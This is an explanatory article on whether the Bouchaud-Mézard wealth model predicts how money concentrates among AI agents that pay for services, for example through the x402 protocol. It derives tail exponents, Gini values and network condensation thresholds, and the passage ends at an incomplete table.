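# Does the Bouchaud-Mézard wealth model predict how resources concentrate among trading AI agents?

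## Heavy tails and the economy of AI agents

The Bouchaud-Mézard model describes mathematically how wealth spreads through a population of agents who invest and trade with one another. The physicists Bouchaud and Mézard proposed it in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy* (2000) to explain why a small part of a population often owns most of the wealth. The review *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) describes an agent in the model as having two sources of income: random returns on what it already owns, and sales to other agents. Its one expense is what it buys from them. Returns and purchases both scale with the agent's wealth, and every agent has the same prospects. A few still end up with far more than the rest, because a run of lucky returns multiplies their wealth faster than trade spreads it.

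AI agents are programs that use large language models and other software to carry out tasks in many steps. Some of them now hold money and pay for what they use. They fit the Bouchaud-Mézard model better than people do in one respect, because an operator (the person or company that funds and controls the agents) can run thousands of copies of one language model with the same instructions and starting funds. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large economy of such agents to emerge, and they suggest giving each user's agent an equal initial sum of a virtual currency so that all can bargain on equal terms. In the Bouchaud-Mézard model, wealth becomes unequal even when everyone starts with the same amount. Whether this also happens among AI agents depends on how they earn, spend and keep money.

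### Power-law tails

Wealth has a power-law tail when, for large W, the probability that an agent's wealth exceeds W is proportional to W^(−μ). The number μ is the tail exponent, and a smaller μ means a heavier tail. Doubling the threshold W anywhere in the tail divides the number of agents above it by 2^μ. With μ = 2, for example, a quarter as many agents hold over $2,000 as hold over $1,000, and a quarter as many hold over $2 million as hold over $1 million.

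Many familiar quantities, such as height, don't have heavy tails. Newman points out in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. If wealth follows an exponential distribution, the share of agents above a given level falls by a constant factor with each additional dollar. About one agent in 22,000 then holds more than ten times the average, and one in 485 million holds more than twenty times. Under a power law with μ = 2 and the same average, the figures are one in 400 and one in 1,600.

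The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, which follows the power law all the way down to some minimum wealth. If a wealth threshold rises by a factor of k, the number of agents above it falls by a factor of k^μ, but their combined wealth falls only by a factor of k^(μ−1), because those who remain are richer. Eliminating k shows that the richest fraction p of the population holds a share p^(1−1/μ) of the total wealth. The top 1% therefore holds 10% of the wealth at μ = 2, 22% at μ = 1.5, and 66% at μ = 1.1.

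The formula applies only when μ is above 1. Below that value, the theoretical average is infinite and the largest fortune is a sizeable share of total wealth, however many agents there are. Bouchaud and Mézard call this wealth condensation. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (Inoua, 2021) cites a result that at μ = 0.5 the total is on average only about twice the largest fortune.

Real distributions rarely follow a power law over their whole range, and the distribution that the Bouchaud-Mézard model produces doesn't either, so the Pareto shares are only a guide to it. Estimating μ from data also takes care. Newman drew a million random numbers from a power law with a true μ of 1.5. He then used the most common method, fitting a straight line to their histogram on logarithmic axes, and got 1.26. That error would raise the implied share of the top 1% from 22% to 39%. He recommends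 a better method, which uses the average logarithm of the values above a chosen cut-off. Its statistical error is roughly μ divided by the square root of the number of values, so μ is uncertain by about a tenth of its value with 100 agents in the tail and nearly a third with ten, which is a serious problem for experiments with small groups.

### The Gini coefficient and its limits

Studies of AI agents more often report a Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0, when all agents hold the same amount, to 1, when one agent holds everything. One way to compute it is to average the absolute difference in holdings over all pairs of agents, then divide by twice the mean holding. The other standard method uses the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total wealth held by the poorest fraction of the population as that fraction grows. The Gini coefficient is the area between this curve and the straight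 line of perfect equality, divided by the total area under the line.

A high Gini coefficient does not show that wealth follows a power law, because very different distributions can have the same Gini. The table compares Pareto distributions, whose Gini is 1/(2μ − 1) when μ is above 1, with other distributions that have an equal Gini. In the lognormal distribution in the last row, the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.96.

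| Distribution | Gini coefficient | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, μ = 2 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Uniform (all values from zero to a maximum equally likely) | 0.33 | 2% |
| Pareto, μ = 1.5 | 0.50 | 22% |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 5.6% |
| Pareto, μ = 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% |
| Lognormal | 0.83 | 36% |

Inoua traces the weakness to how the Gini coefficient responds when one agent's wealth changes. The response depends on the agent's rank and ignores how far ahead of the others it is. Even a Gini close to 1 does not show that wealth follows a power law. Inoue, Ghosh and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology*, show that the Gini of a lognormal distribution approaches 1 as its spread grows. Agents that gained and lost random percentages and never traded would produce such a lognormal, with a spread that widens over time, so their Gini would climb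 towards 1 without a power law ever forming. The Gini can also be high when the distribution has no tail at all. If 2% of wallets hold $100 each and the other 98% are empty, the Gini is 0.98.

Evidence for a power law therefore has to come from the largest holdings, and has to show that a power law fits them better than alternatives such as a lognormal. Newman lists several quantities that range over many orders of magnitude but don't follow a power law. One is the abundance of North American bird species, which is probably lognormal.

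### How an agent pays

Much of the public evidence on agents' spending comes from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced it in May 2025. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen et al., 2026) names three competing protocols, from Google, Visa, and Stripe with Tempo Labs, and reports that x402 has by far the most traffic. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new x402 Foundation with 40 member organisations would take over governance of the protocol from Coinbase, with support for payment cards as well as stablecoins. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer keeps its value at one dollar. Nearly all x402 payments so far have used a stablecoin called USDC.

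The protocol takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web's request protocol set aside and which went almost unused for decades. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* divides a purchase into eleven steps, which come down to six:

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for something that costs money, such as a stock quote.
2. The seller's server replies "402 Payment Required" and states the price, the accepted token, the blockchain network and the address to pay.
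3. The agent signs an authorisation with the key to its wallet, permitting a transfer of that sum to that address, and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server checks the authorisation, usually through a facilitator, a service that verifies payments on sellers' behalf.
5. The facilitator relays the authorisation to the blockchain, a public ledger, and waits for the transfer to go through.
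6. The server delivers the quote together with a confirmation of payment.

Cloudflare's *x402* describes a variant in which the agent authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, so the price need not be fixed in advance. This suits a service whose cost depends on the length of its output. The facilitator executes the transfer but never holds the money, according to the *Facilitator* page of x402's documentation.

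For each transfer, the ledger shows who paid, who received and how much, but not what the buyer got or which operator controls the wallets on either side. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the facilitator's address appears as the sender. Anyone who counted senders would mistake a few relay services for the paying agents and would find extreme concentration where there may be none. Some payments don't appear individually because Circle, the company that issues USDC, runs a service that bundles many tiny authorisations into one settlement.

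### What agents buy and what they own

Agents pay for model calls, data, web searches and software tools. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a move from subscriptions to payment per query, slice of data or model call. In tests reported in *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), agents bought company filings for as little as a tenth of a cent and web searches for about a cent.

A record of data purchases would also leave out most of the agents' costs in those tests. Chen and colleagues gave 12 model configurations 76 financial research questions and counted both the data fees, which the agents paid through x402, and the cost of running the models (inference). Inference made up between 58.4% and 99.9% of the total. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of 0.7 cents per question on data and $2.20 on inference, while GPT-6 Luna spent 1.1 cents and 1.5 cents. The team works for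 a company that operates an inference gateway, and it valued inference at list prices, so inference would be a somewhat smaller share of the total for large customers with discounts. Even so, two agents with identical data bills could differ more than a hundredfold in the resources they consume.

The Bouchaud-Mézard model assumes a single quantity called wealth. Agents carry it forward over time, gain or lose random percentages of it, and pass part of it to other agents. Several quantities could count as an AI agent's wealth, and some meet these conditions better than others.

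A wallet balance is the closest match to wealth in the Bouchaud-Mézard model. It persists from one task to the next, and it can grow if the agent sells services or trades and keeps the proceeds. A budget usually works as a cap instead. In the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, the client set a spending limit for each task that the agent could not raise. Companies may also treat agents' spending as an internal cost. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes charging it back to the trading desk that used the service, in which case the wealth belongs to the desk. Access to computing power is the resource that many agents need most, and Tomašev and colleagues list it among the things agents might bid for, along with proprietary datasets and priority slots for running tasks. But an hour of computing is gone once an agent uses it. It can compound only if the resulting work earns more than the hour cost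 and the agent may spend those earnings on more hours.

Earnings are a flow, an amount per day or month, whereas a balance is a stock, an amount at one moment. A flow and a stock can rank agents in opposite order. Suppose one agent spends $3,000 a month from a wallet that its owner refills every hour and that never contains more than $5. Another agent keeps $3,000 in its wallet and never spends any of it. The first agent makes all the payments but holds almost none of the money.

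The Bouchaud-Mézard model can be tested against payment data because it links payments to wealth. Every agent spends the same share of its wealth per unit of time, so over a short period outgoing payments are exactly as unequal as wealth. In the simplest version, where every agent trades equally with every other, all agents receive the same amount. Payment records showing that a few wallets collect most of the revenue would contradict that version, even if outgoing payments matched it well. The assumption of a common spending share is also doubtful for deployed agents, since a company can keep many wallets nearly empty and top them up from one treasury.

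Measured inequality depends on the quantity chosen, even within a single system. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) examines a deployed economy of language-model agents. In one snapshot from October 2026, the Gini was 0.582 for a score that taxes and refunds partly even out, and 0.745 for the number of items the agents had created. With only 22 places in the main calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the score's Gini ran from 0.41 to 0.72, a range from moderate to severe inequality.

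### Two questions in one

A Gini coefficient or a top share can show whether resources concentrate among AI agents, provided it is clear whether the figure describes balances or payments and whether it counts wallets or operators. For the Bouchaud-Mézard mechanism to be the cause of that concentration, agents with equal prospects would have to gain, lose and spend in proportion to what they hold. The tail exponent would also have to change as the model requires when the amount of trade or the size of the random gains changes.

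A power law alone would not settle the second question, since many unrelated processes produce one. Better agents may win better deals; Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate more successfully for their users. Buyers may favor sellers that are already popular (preferential attachment). A single operator may also control thousands of wallets that look independent.

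The cause of concentration matters for proposals such as giving agents equal starting funds. If concentration comes from compounding luck, equal funds only delay it, and more trade or regular redistribution would do more to limit it. If it comes from differences in ability, equal funds don't remove those differences, which are present from the start.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted the Bouchaud-Mézard model to AI agents. Work on the model continues, mostly in physics. For example, *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) treats it alongside growing surfaces and biological populations. Research on agents' spending has developed separately, with its own experiments and payment records. Most of it measures inequality but not the random returns or spending shares that the model takes as inputs.

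## The model solved for identical agents

Bouchaud and Mézard build the model on one equation for W_i, the wealth of agent i:

dW_i/dt = η_i(t) W_i + Σ_j J_ij W_j − Σ_j J_ji W_i

The left side is the rate at which agent i's wealth changes. On the right, η_i(t) W_i is the return on what the agent owns. The rate η_i(t) fluctuates randomly around a mean m, with variance 2σ². The sum Σ_j J_ij W_j is the agent's income from sales, where J_ij is the fraction of its wealth that agent j spends on agent i's products per unit of time. The last sum is what agent i spends on other agents' products.

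Suppose an agent has $1,000. In one month it earns a 3% return, receives $15 from customers and spends 2% of its wealth on services, so it ends with $1,025. A second agent with $100,000 and the same 3% return earns $3,000 and spends $2,000. In the equation, its greater wealth doesn't increase its sales, which depend on its customers' wealth.

Bouchaud and Mézard justify the form of the equation by a symmetry. The unit of money is arbitrary, so the equation should still hold if wealth is counted in cents instead of dollars. It does, because multiplying every W by 100 multiplies both sides by 100. A fixed wage of five units an hour would break the symmetry. The symmetry doesn't require every agent to spend the same share of its wealth, since the share could depend on how rich the agent is compared with the average, which is the same in any unit. Bouchaud and Mézard therefore need a separate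 assumption that the shares are equal, which they call reasonable.

### From many agents to one equation

In the mean-field case every agent trades equally with every other, so J_ij = J/N in a population of N agents. *Universality of Top Rank Statistics for Brownian Reshuffling* (2024) describes this as a common pool: all agents pay in a fixed share of their wealth and draw out equal amounts. Agent i pays J W_i and receives J W̄, where W̄ is average wealth:

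dW_i/dt = η_i(t) W_i + J(W̄ − W_i)

Adding this up over all agents removes the exchange term, because every payment that leaves one agent reaches another. In a large population the random returns average out too, and what remains is steady growth:

W̄(t) = W̄(0) exp((m + σ²)t)

The extra σ² comes from compounding. Suppose half the agents multiply their wealth by e^0.2 and the other half by e^(−0.2). The average logarithm of wealth doesn't change, so m is zero. But average wealth rises by 2%, which is σ² in this example, and the whole increase goes to the lucky half.

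The averaging step needs checking because one very rich agent's luck could move the average. *Switching diffusivity selects Pareto tail exponent in random growth with redistribution* (Arutkin and Vallée, 2026) shows that the step is consistent with the result. When the tail exponent μ is above 1, the largest fortune grows only as N^(1/μ) times the average, so its share of the total shrinks to zero as the population N grows.

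The next step is to divide each agent's wealth by the average. For w_i = W_i/W̄ the equation becomes

dw_i/dt = (η_i(t) − m − σ²) w_i + J(1 − w_i)

Every agent's return η_i(t) fluctuates around the same mean m, which cancels out of relative wealth, as *Wealth rheology* (2021) also notes. A boom that raises everyone's wealth by the same percentage leaves relative positions unchanged. Relative wealth then depends only on random returns, with strength σ², and a pull towards the average, with strength J.

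This equation follows a single agent along a random path. The Fokker-Planck equation describes the whole population instead, through P(w, t), the density of agents with relative wealth w at time t:

∂P/∂t = −∂/∂w [J(1 − w)P] + σ² ∂²/∂w² [w²P]

The term with J moves agents towards w = 1. The term with σ² spreads them out, and the factor w² makes the spreading stronger for the rich, because a random 10% of a large fortune is a large sum. After a long time the two flows cancel at every level of wealth:

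J(1 − w)P = σ² d(w²P)/dw

Writing Q for w²P and dividing both sides by σ²Q gives

d(ln Q)/dw = (J/σ²)(1/w² − 1/w)

and integrating gives ln Q = −(J/σ²)(1/w + ln w) plus a constant. Since P = Q/w², the stationary density is

P(w) = Z exp(−(μ − 1)/w) / w^(1+μ), with μ = 1 + J/σ²

The constant Z = (μ − 1)^μ/Γ(μ), where Γ is the gamma function, makes the probabilities add up to one. The distribution is an inverse gamma distribution. Some later papers write the variance of the returns as σ² instead of 2σ², so their formula is μ = 1 + 2J/σ².

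For large w the exponential factor is close to 1, so the density falls as w^(−1−μ) and the share of agents above w falls as w^(−μ), which is the power-law tail. For small w the exponential factor brings the density close to zero. Few agents have tiny balances because every agent receives the same income J W̄, which is large compared with such a balance. At μ = 2, 41% of agents have less than half the average, but only one in 2,000 has less than a tenth of it.

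### Inequality without skill

All agents in this calculation have the same m, σ² and J. *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* suggests reading a lasting difference in mean returns as skill and passing fluctuations as luck. On that reading, these agents are equally skilled. Still, at μ = 2, about one in 214 has at least ten times the average wealth on a given day, and an observer might take those agents for better investors. If copies of one AI model have very different balances, that alone is not evidence that some copies made better decisions.

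Trade limits this inequality. *On absence of steady state in the Bouchaud-Mézard network model* (Liu and Serota, 2017) gives a formula for how fast the lognormal wealth distribution widens when agents never trade. With σ² = 0.01 per year and equal starting wealth, the Gini coefficient without trade reaches 0.68 after 100 years and 0.95 after 400. If the agents spend 1% of their wealth on one another each year, the coefficient settles at 0.50.

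Because J/σ² is positive whenever there is any trade at all, μ is always above 1. The mean-field case therefore produces a heavy tail but never condensation. (This changes when each agent has only a few trading partners.)

A small population can look condensed even when it is not. Bernard, Bouchaud and Le Doussal (2025), in *A mean-field theory for heterogeneous random growth with redistribution*, measure concentration by the sum of the squared wealth shares, which is the chance that two randomly chosen dollars have the same owner. For μ below 2, this sum shrinks with population size as N^(−2(μ−1)/μ), which is very slow when μ is near 1. They conclude that a population looks condensed once μ − 1 falls to about 1/ln N, or roughly 0.2 for 100 agents and 0.07 for a million. An experiment with 100 agents therefore could not distinguish μ = 1.1 from true condensation.

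### How unequal the agents become

The Gini coefficient follows exactly from the stationary density. Let q be the probability that the owner of a randomly chosen dollar is richer than a randomly chosen agent. The height of the Lorenz curve at an agent's rank is the probability that a random dollar belongs to someone poorer than that agent, so the area under the curve is 1 − q and the Gini coefficient is 2q − 1.

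A random dollar is more likely to belong to a rich agent, in proportion to wealth. Its owner's wealth therefore has a density proportional to wP(w), which is again an inverse gamma density, with μ − 1 in place of μ. The reciprocals of the two agents' wealth then follow gamma distributions with shape parameters μ (for the random agent) and μ − 1 (for the dollar's owner) and the same scale. The dollar's owner is the richer one when its reciprocal makes up less than half of the sum of the two. For gamma variables with a common scale, that fraction follows a beta distribution, so

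Gini = 2 I_½(μ − 1, μ) − 1

where I_½, the regularised incomplete beta function, is the chance that a beta variable with these two parameters falls below one half. At μ = 2 the function equals 3/4 and the Gini is 0.5. At μ = 3 it equals 11/16, which gives 0.375. Menale and Toscani (2025), in *Measuring inequality in society-oriented Lotka–Volterra-type kinetic equations*, quote a formula without the beta function, Γ(μ − ½)/(√π Γ(μ)). They state it for μ above 2, but it holds for every μ above 1 and gives the same values.

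The same method gives the top 1%'s share of wealth. We find the wealth level that 1% of agents exceed, then calculate the probability that a randomly chosen dollar belongs to an agent above that level.

| J/σ² | μ | Gini coefficient | Share held by the top 1% | Wealth needed to enter the top 1% | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 27% | 8.7 times the average | 0.42 times the average |
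| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 14% | 6.7 times the average | 0.60 times the average |
| 2 | 3 | 0.375 | 7% | 4.6 times the average | 0.75 times the average |

These distributions are more unequal than Pareto distributions with the same μ. At μ = 2, a Pareto distribution has a Gini of 0.33 and a minimum wealth of half the average, whereas the Bouchaud-Mézard model puts many agents below that level. The μ inferred from a published Gini coefficient therefore depends on the model used. A Gini of 0.5 corresponds to μ = 1.5 under the Pareto formula and to μ = 2 under the Bouchaud-Mézard model.

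### How rich and poor change places

The distribution settles, but individual agents keep moving within it. An agent that now has ten times the average wealth has an expected wealth of 1 + 9e^(−Jt) times the average after a time t. If agents spend 1% of their wealth per year (J = 0.01), its expected wealth after a century is 4.3 times the average.

Bouchaud and Mézard calculate how long an agent's present wealth remains informative about its future wealth. This relaxation time is

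- 1/((μ − 1)σ²), which equals 1/J, when μ is above 2;
- 4/(μ²σ²) when μ is below 2.

Bouchaud and Mézard take σ to be about 10% per square root of a year, so σ² is 0.01 per year. For μ to be 2, J must then be 1% per year, and the relaxation time is about 100 years. With the same σ², the relaxation time is about 180 years at μ = 1.5 and 50 years at μ = 3. They concede that this 1% spending rate looks low for people.

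The formulas work in any unit of time. Agents whose balances fluctuate as much in an hour as a household's wealth does in a year would need about 100 hours to reach the distribution. The exponent depends only on the ratio J/σ², so doubling both the trading rate J and the variance σ² of random gains and losses produces the same distribution in half the time.

The tail of the wealth distribution takes longer to form than the rest. In *Correlation and Relaxation Times for a Stochastic Process*, Liu and Serota (2016) start all agents with equal wealth and find that the variance approaches its final value over a time 1/(2(μ − 2)σ²). At μ = 2.2 this is three times Bouchaud and Mézard's relaxation time, and it grows without limit as μ falls to 2. An experiment that gives agents equal funds and stops early would therefore produce too few very rich agents, and researchers might wrongly reject the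 model.

In a finite population, the random returns never average out completely. Medo (2008), *Breakdown of the mean-field approximation in a wealth distribution model*, shows that average wealth therefore wanders randomly, so wealth measured in dollars has no stationary distribution. The time before this effect matters is proportional to the number of agents. In Medo's calculation for 10,000 agents at μ = 3, with time measured in units of 1/J, the variance of wealth was almost constant between times 2 and 300, and different agents' wealth was strongly correlated by about time 10,000.

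This result does not prove that any finite population eventually condenses, although *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* cites it as proof. Medo compares each agent's wealth with its expected value, and agents fall far below that because the whole economy usually does. In simulations of 8,192 agents at μ = 3, Liu and Serota found that the distribution of relative wealth kept its inverse gamma shape while the average drifted. Comparisons with data should therefore use w_i, each agent's wealth divided by the current average.

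### The model in rounds

Experiments usually proceed in rounds, and Bouchaud and Mézard also give a version for discrete time. In each round of length τ, an agent passes on a share Jτ of its wealth, receives the same share of the average, and multiplies the result by a random factor A:

W_i(t + τ) = [Jτ W̄ + (1 − Jτ) W_i] A

The mathematician Harry Kesten studied random sequences of this kind in 1973. The tail exponent is the solution above 1 of

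(1 − Jτ)^μ ⟨A^μ⟩ = ⟨A⟩^μ

where the angle brackets denote an average over the random factor. The returns no longer need to follow a bell curve. As the rounds become very short, the solution approaches 1 + J/σ².

The short formula is only approximate for large bets. If each agent gains or loses 10% per round with equal probability, passing on 0.5% per round gives μ = 2, as the short formula predicts. If the agents gain or lose 50%, the short formula gives 12.5% as the share that produces μ = 2, but the exact equation gives 10.6%.

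A power law can also fail to appear. With the same 50% bets, an agent that passes on more than a third of its wealth each round cannot keep growing relative to the average, even if it wins every time. At 40%, an agent that won every bet would approach six times the average wealth but never exceed it. Experiments with generous redistribution and capped winnings may therefore have no power-law tail to measure, even if every agent follows the model's rules.

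### Taxes

Bouchaud and Mézard add two taxes to the mean-field case. The income tax takes φ_I times the change in an agent's wealth, and pays money back when wealth falls. The capital tax takes a fraction φ_C of wealth per unit of time. The government shares out part of the revenue equally among all agents, and the rest leaves the economy. The part shared out is f_I for the income tax and f_C for the capital tax. Their formula for the exponent simplifies to

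μ = 1 + (1 + φ_I)(J + f_I φ_I γ + f_C φ_C)/σ²

where γ is the growth rate of average wealth after tax:

γ = (m + σ²/(1 + φ_I) − φ_C(1 − f_C)) / (1 + φ_I(1 − f_I))

The income tax narrows the wealth distribution even if none of the revenue is redistributed, because it shrinks both random gains and random losses. Redistributing the revenue adds to the equal income that every agent receives, which works like extra trade.

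A capital tax that isn't redistributed takes the same percentage from every agent, so on its own it leaves relative wealth unchanged. Combined with a redistributed income tax, it widens inequality, because it slows growth, which reduces income tax revenue and shrinks the equal payments to all agents. The table shows the effect for σ² = 0.01, J = 0.01 and m = 0.03 per year, with φ_I = 0.25 (which takes 20% of income before tax) and a capital tax of 2% per year.

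| Taxes | Growth of average wealth per year | μ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 2.00 |
| Income tax, none redistributed | 3.0% | 2.25 |
| Income tax, all redistributed | 3.8% | 3.44 |
| The same, plus a capital tax that leaves the economy | 1.8% | 2.81 |
| The same, plus a capital tax that is all redistributed | 3.8% | 5.94 |

The capital tax reduces inequality only if f_C is above f_I φ_I/(1 + φ_I), which is 20% in this example. For AI agents, the closest equivalent of a capital tax whose revenue leaves the economy is a percentage fee that a platform charges on balances and keeps. Such a fee makes all agents poorer without making them more equal. If the platform also taxes the agents' earnings and shares out the revenue among them, the fee makes them less equal.

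### What the tail depends on

The power law rests on five assumptions, and some failures matter much more than others.

*Random returns are proportional to wealth.* Wagner (2025), in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, notes that poorer people build wealth mainly from wages, which add to it, while the rich build it from assets, which multiply it. Only multiplicative growth produces a power law. Yakovenko and Rosser's *Colloquium* (2009) describes a trading model in which agents exchange a fixed total of money and goods, which produces an exponential tail instead.

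Size can also weaken the proportionality between an agent's wealth and its gains and losses. If an agent with four times the money runs four times as many independent tasks, their results partly cancel, so its net gains and losses are typically only twice as large in dollars. The factor w² in the Fokker-Planck equation then becomes w, and the stationary distribution has an exponential tail instead of a power law, which requires rich and poor agents' percentage returns to be equally volatile.

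The solution also assumes that the strength of the noise stays constant over time. Arutkin and Vallée let each agent switch at random between calm and volatile periods. In their example, the average noise strength implies μ = 3.54, but the true exponent falls towards 1.91 as the periods lengthen. Estimating μ from average volatility would then predict too few very rich agents.

*Shocks are independent.* Like the mean return, a gain or loss that affects all agents equally does not change their relative wealth, so σ² includes only the part of the noise that differs between agents.

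*Spending is proportional to wealth.* The tail exponent μ depends on how the richest agents spend. If most agents spend 1% of their wealth per year but the richest spend only 0.5%, μ at σ² = 0.01 is 1.5 instead of 2. If the richest stop spending in proportion to their wealth, μ falls towards 1.

According to *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, Scafetta and colleagues also criticized the assumption as a description of trade in 2004, because the exchange term constantly moves wealth from rich to poor. A person who buys a house gives up money but gets an asset of similar value, so their wealth barely changes. The objection is weaker for an AI agent that buys model calls, because it uses them up and keeps nothing it could resell.

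*Partners are fixed.* The coefficients J_ij never change, so agents don't move to cheaper sellers or crowd around successful ones. The mean-field case also connects every agent to every other. Tarabolo's online simulator, *Bouchaud-Mézard Model*, shows what happens when agents trade only with their neighbours on a network.

*Agents are permanent.* In the model, no agent enters, leaves, goes bankrupt or receives money from outside. Large fortunes come from long runs of good returns, but the owner of a trading AI agent can end a run by shutting the agent down or withdrawing its balance. The formula μ = 1 + J/σ² applies only if agents keep their winnings for at least several relaxation times.

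## What the shape of the trading network changes

The formula μ = 1 + J/σ² assumes that every agent trades equally with every other. If each agent has only a few partners, wealth becomes more concentrated, even though everyone spends the same share of it as before. Suppose each agent spends 1% of its wealth a month, and a run of good returns leaves one agent with 100 times the average wealth. Each month it spends as much as an average agent owns. If it trades equally with everyone, this money spreads over the whole population. If it has only four partners, each receives a quarter of the money, which is 25 times a typical agent's monthly income. The partners grow rich too, and part of what they spend goes back to the first agent. The money therefore stays within a small group of agents, and the next run of good returns there multiplies it before it has spread far.

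### Condensation on a sparse network

Bouchaud and Mézard simulated their model on a random graph, a network that links every pair of agents with the same small probability. Agents had four partners on average, and each agent passed a share J/4 of its wealth to each partner per unit of time. The wealth distribution kept its power-law tail, and the exponent μ still depended only on J/σ², but μ was lower than the mean-field formula predicts. It fell to 1, the threshold below which wealth condenses, at a J/σ² of about 0.3, where the formula gives 1.3.

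Bouchaud and Mézard measured condensation with Y₂, the sum of the squared wealth shares. In a very large population, the average of Y₂ is 1 − μ when μ is below 1, and zero when μ is above 1. At μ = 0.7, two random dollars have the same owner 30% of the time, whether there are ten thousand agents or ten million. In the simulations, Y₂ agreed well with the value of 1 − μ estimated from the slope of the tail, so the fitted slope is not the only evidence for condensation.

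When a few agents hold a finite share of the wealth, almost all the others have next to nothing. Burda, Krzywicki and Martin (2008), in *Adaptive networks of trading agents*, simulated 1,000 agents with an average of four partners each and J/σ² set to 0.01. They found μ close to 0.45 on three very different kinds of fixed network, and about 80% of the agents had less than 1% of the average wealth, which they call "poverty condensation".

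### Following a dollar through the network

Following a single dollar helps explain the transition. At each moment the dollar either stays with its owner or passes to a partner, and it grows or shrinks with its current holder's returns. An agent's wealth is the sum over all the routes by which money could have reached it, each weighted by the share of spending that followed it and the returns along the way.

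Physicists know this sum as the directed polymer problem. A directed polymer is a flexible chain stretched through a disordered material, and the direction of stretching corresponds to time in the wealth model. The chain wanders freely when the disorder is weak but sticks to a few favourable paths when it is strong. Wealth condensation corresponds to the strong-disorder case, in which a few routes outweigh all the others combined and wealth concentrates where they end.

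Bouchaud and Mézard used this correspondence to solve a version in which partners change. In every round of length τ, each agent draws c new partners at random. Wealth condenses if

σ²τ + Jτ ln(Jτ/c) + (1 − Jτ) ln(1 − Jτ) > 0

The first term comes from the random returns. The other two are negative and measure how widely trade spreads the dollar's possible routes in one round. With four partners and 1% of wealth spent per round, wealth condenses only if J/σ² is below 0.14, about half the threshold for fixed partners. Raising the number of partners to 100 lowers the threshold only to 0.10.

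Changing partners more often also helps, because agents then spend less between changes. If agents spend 0.1% per round and have four partners, the threshold is 0.11, and it approaches zero as rounds get shorter. An AI agent that makes a new choice of suppliers for each task is closer to this version than to the fixed network, provided it chooses at random.

If agents spend everything they have in each round, condensation begins at σ²τ = ln c. With four partners, that means returns that typically multiply or divide wealth by more than five in a single round. Writing σ_c² for the critical value of σ², μ equals σ_c/σ in the condensed state and σ_c²/σ² outside it. (The paper prints the second ratio upside down.)

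### Agents on a grid

If agents trade only with those near them on a line or a two-dimensional grid, a large population always condenses in the long run, however much the agents trade, and μ falls towards zero. On a line of N agents, the ratio of the largest fortune to the median grows roughly as e^√N. For 10,000 agents, this ratio is on the order of e^100, whereas a power law with μ = 2 gives a ratio of about 100. In three or more dimensions, as on the random graph, the outcome depends on J/σ². *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* describes the same division for polymers, which can wander freely only above two dimensions and when the noise is weak.

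The number of dimensions determines whether money comes back. A dollar that moves at random on a line or a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point again and again, so trade keeps bringing wealth back to the same agents. In three dimensions, it may never return. *Phase transitions for the long-time behavior of interacting diffusions* (Greven and Den Hollander, 2007) gives the rigorous results for infinite grids. If return is certain, the wealth at any given place dies out at any level of noise, although average wealth stays constant, and the remaining wealth collects in ever larger amounts in ever fewer places.

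### Infinite variance and condensation

If return is not certain, Greven and Den Hollander distinguish three regimes. Under weak noise, wealth settles into a distribution with a finite variance. Under moderate noise, it still settles, but the variance is infinite. Under strong noise, wealth dies out locally, the equivalent of condensation. The variance becomes infinite when the tail exponent μ falls to 2, whereas condensation requires μ below 1. They argue that the moderate regime exists but leave the full proof to a later paper.

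In the notation used here, their condition for a finite variance is that J/σ² must exceed the expected number of times a randomly moving dollar visits its starting agent, counting the start as one visit. In the mean-field case the dollar practically never returns, so the threshold is 1. On a cubic grid it is about 1.52. The same calculation gives 1.5 for an endless branching network in which every agent has four partners, and a sparse random graph looks like such a network around each agent.

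*Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network* (Ichinomiya, 2012) reached a similar figure by approximation. It assumed that partners' wealth is independent of one another's, and that the average wealth of an agent's partners changes more slowly than the agent's own. If each agent has k partners, the variance of wealth then becomes infinite at J/σ² = k/(k − 1), or 1.33 for four partners. The paper's simulations of 1,000 agents gave about 1.4.

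Ichinomiya calls this point wealth condensation, but condensation in Bouchaud and Mézard's sense requires a J/σ² several times smaller. Between the two points, the tail is very heavy, yet the largest fortune's share of total wealth still shrinks as the population grows. Burda, Johnston and colleagues use the word in a third sense in *Wealth Condensation in Pareto Macro-Economies*. They fix the total wealth and assume that each agent's wealth follows a power-law distribution. Condensation then occurs only when μ is above 1 and there is more wealth than the distribution can absorb, in which case a single agent holds the whole excess.

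The sparse network also contains many more poor agents. In Ichinomiya's simulation with four partners and J/σ² = 2, the density of agents at a tenth of the average wealth was around 0.1, roughly a thousand times the mean-field value. An agent has a low income if all its partners are poor, which cannot happen when every agent trades with all the others.

The 2012 method works only while the variance is finite. Ichinomiya (2013), in *Power-law exponent of the Bouchaud-Mézard model on regular random network*, extended it to heavier tails and derived an equation for the exponent. With a = J/σ² and k partners per agent, it reads

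Γ(1 + a − μ) a^μ / Γ(1 + a) = k^(μ−1)

The value μ = 1 always solves this equation, but Ichinomiya discards it because it doesn't depend on the amount of trade. The other solution gives the exponents below.

| J/σ² | μ with 4 partners | μ with 10 partners | μ when all trade with all |
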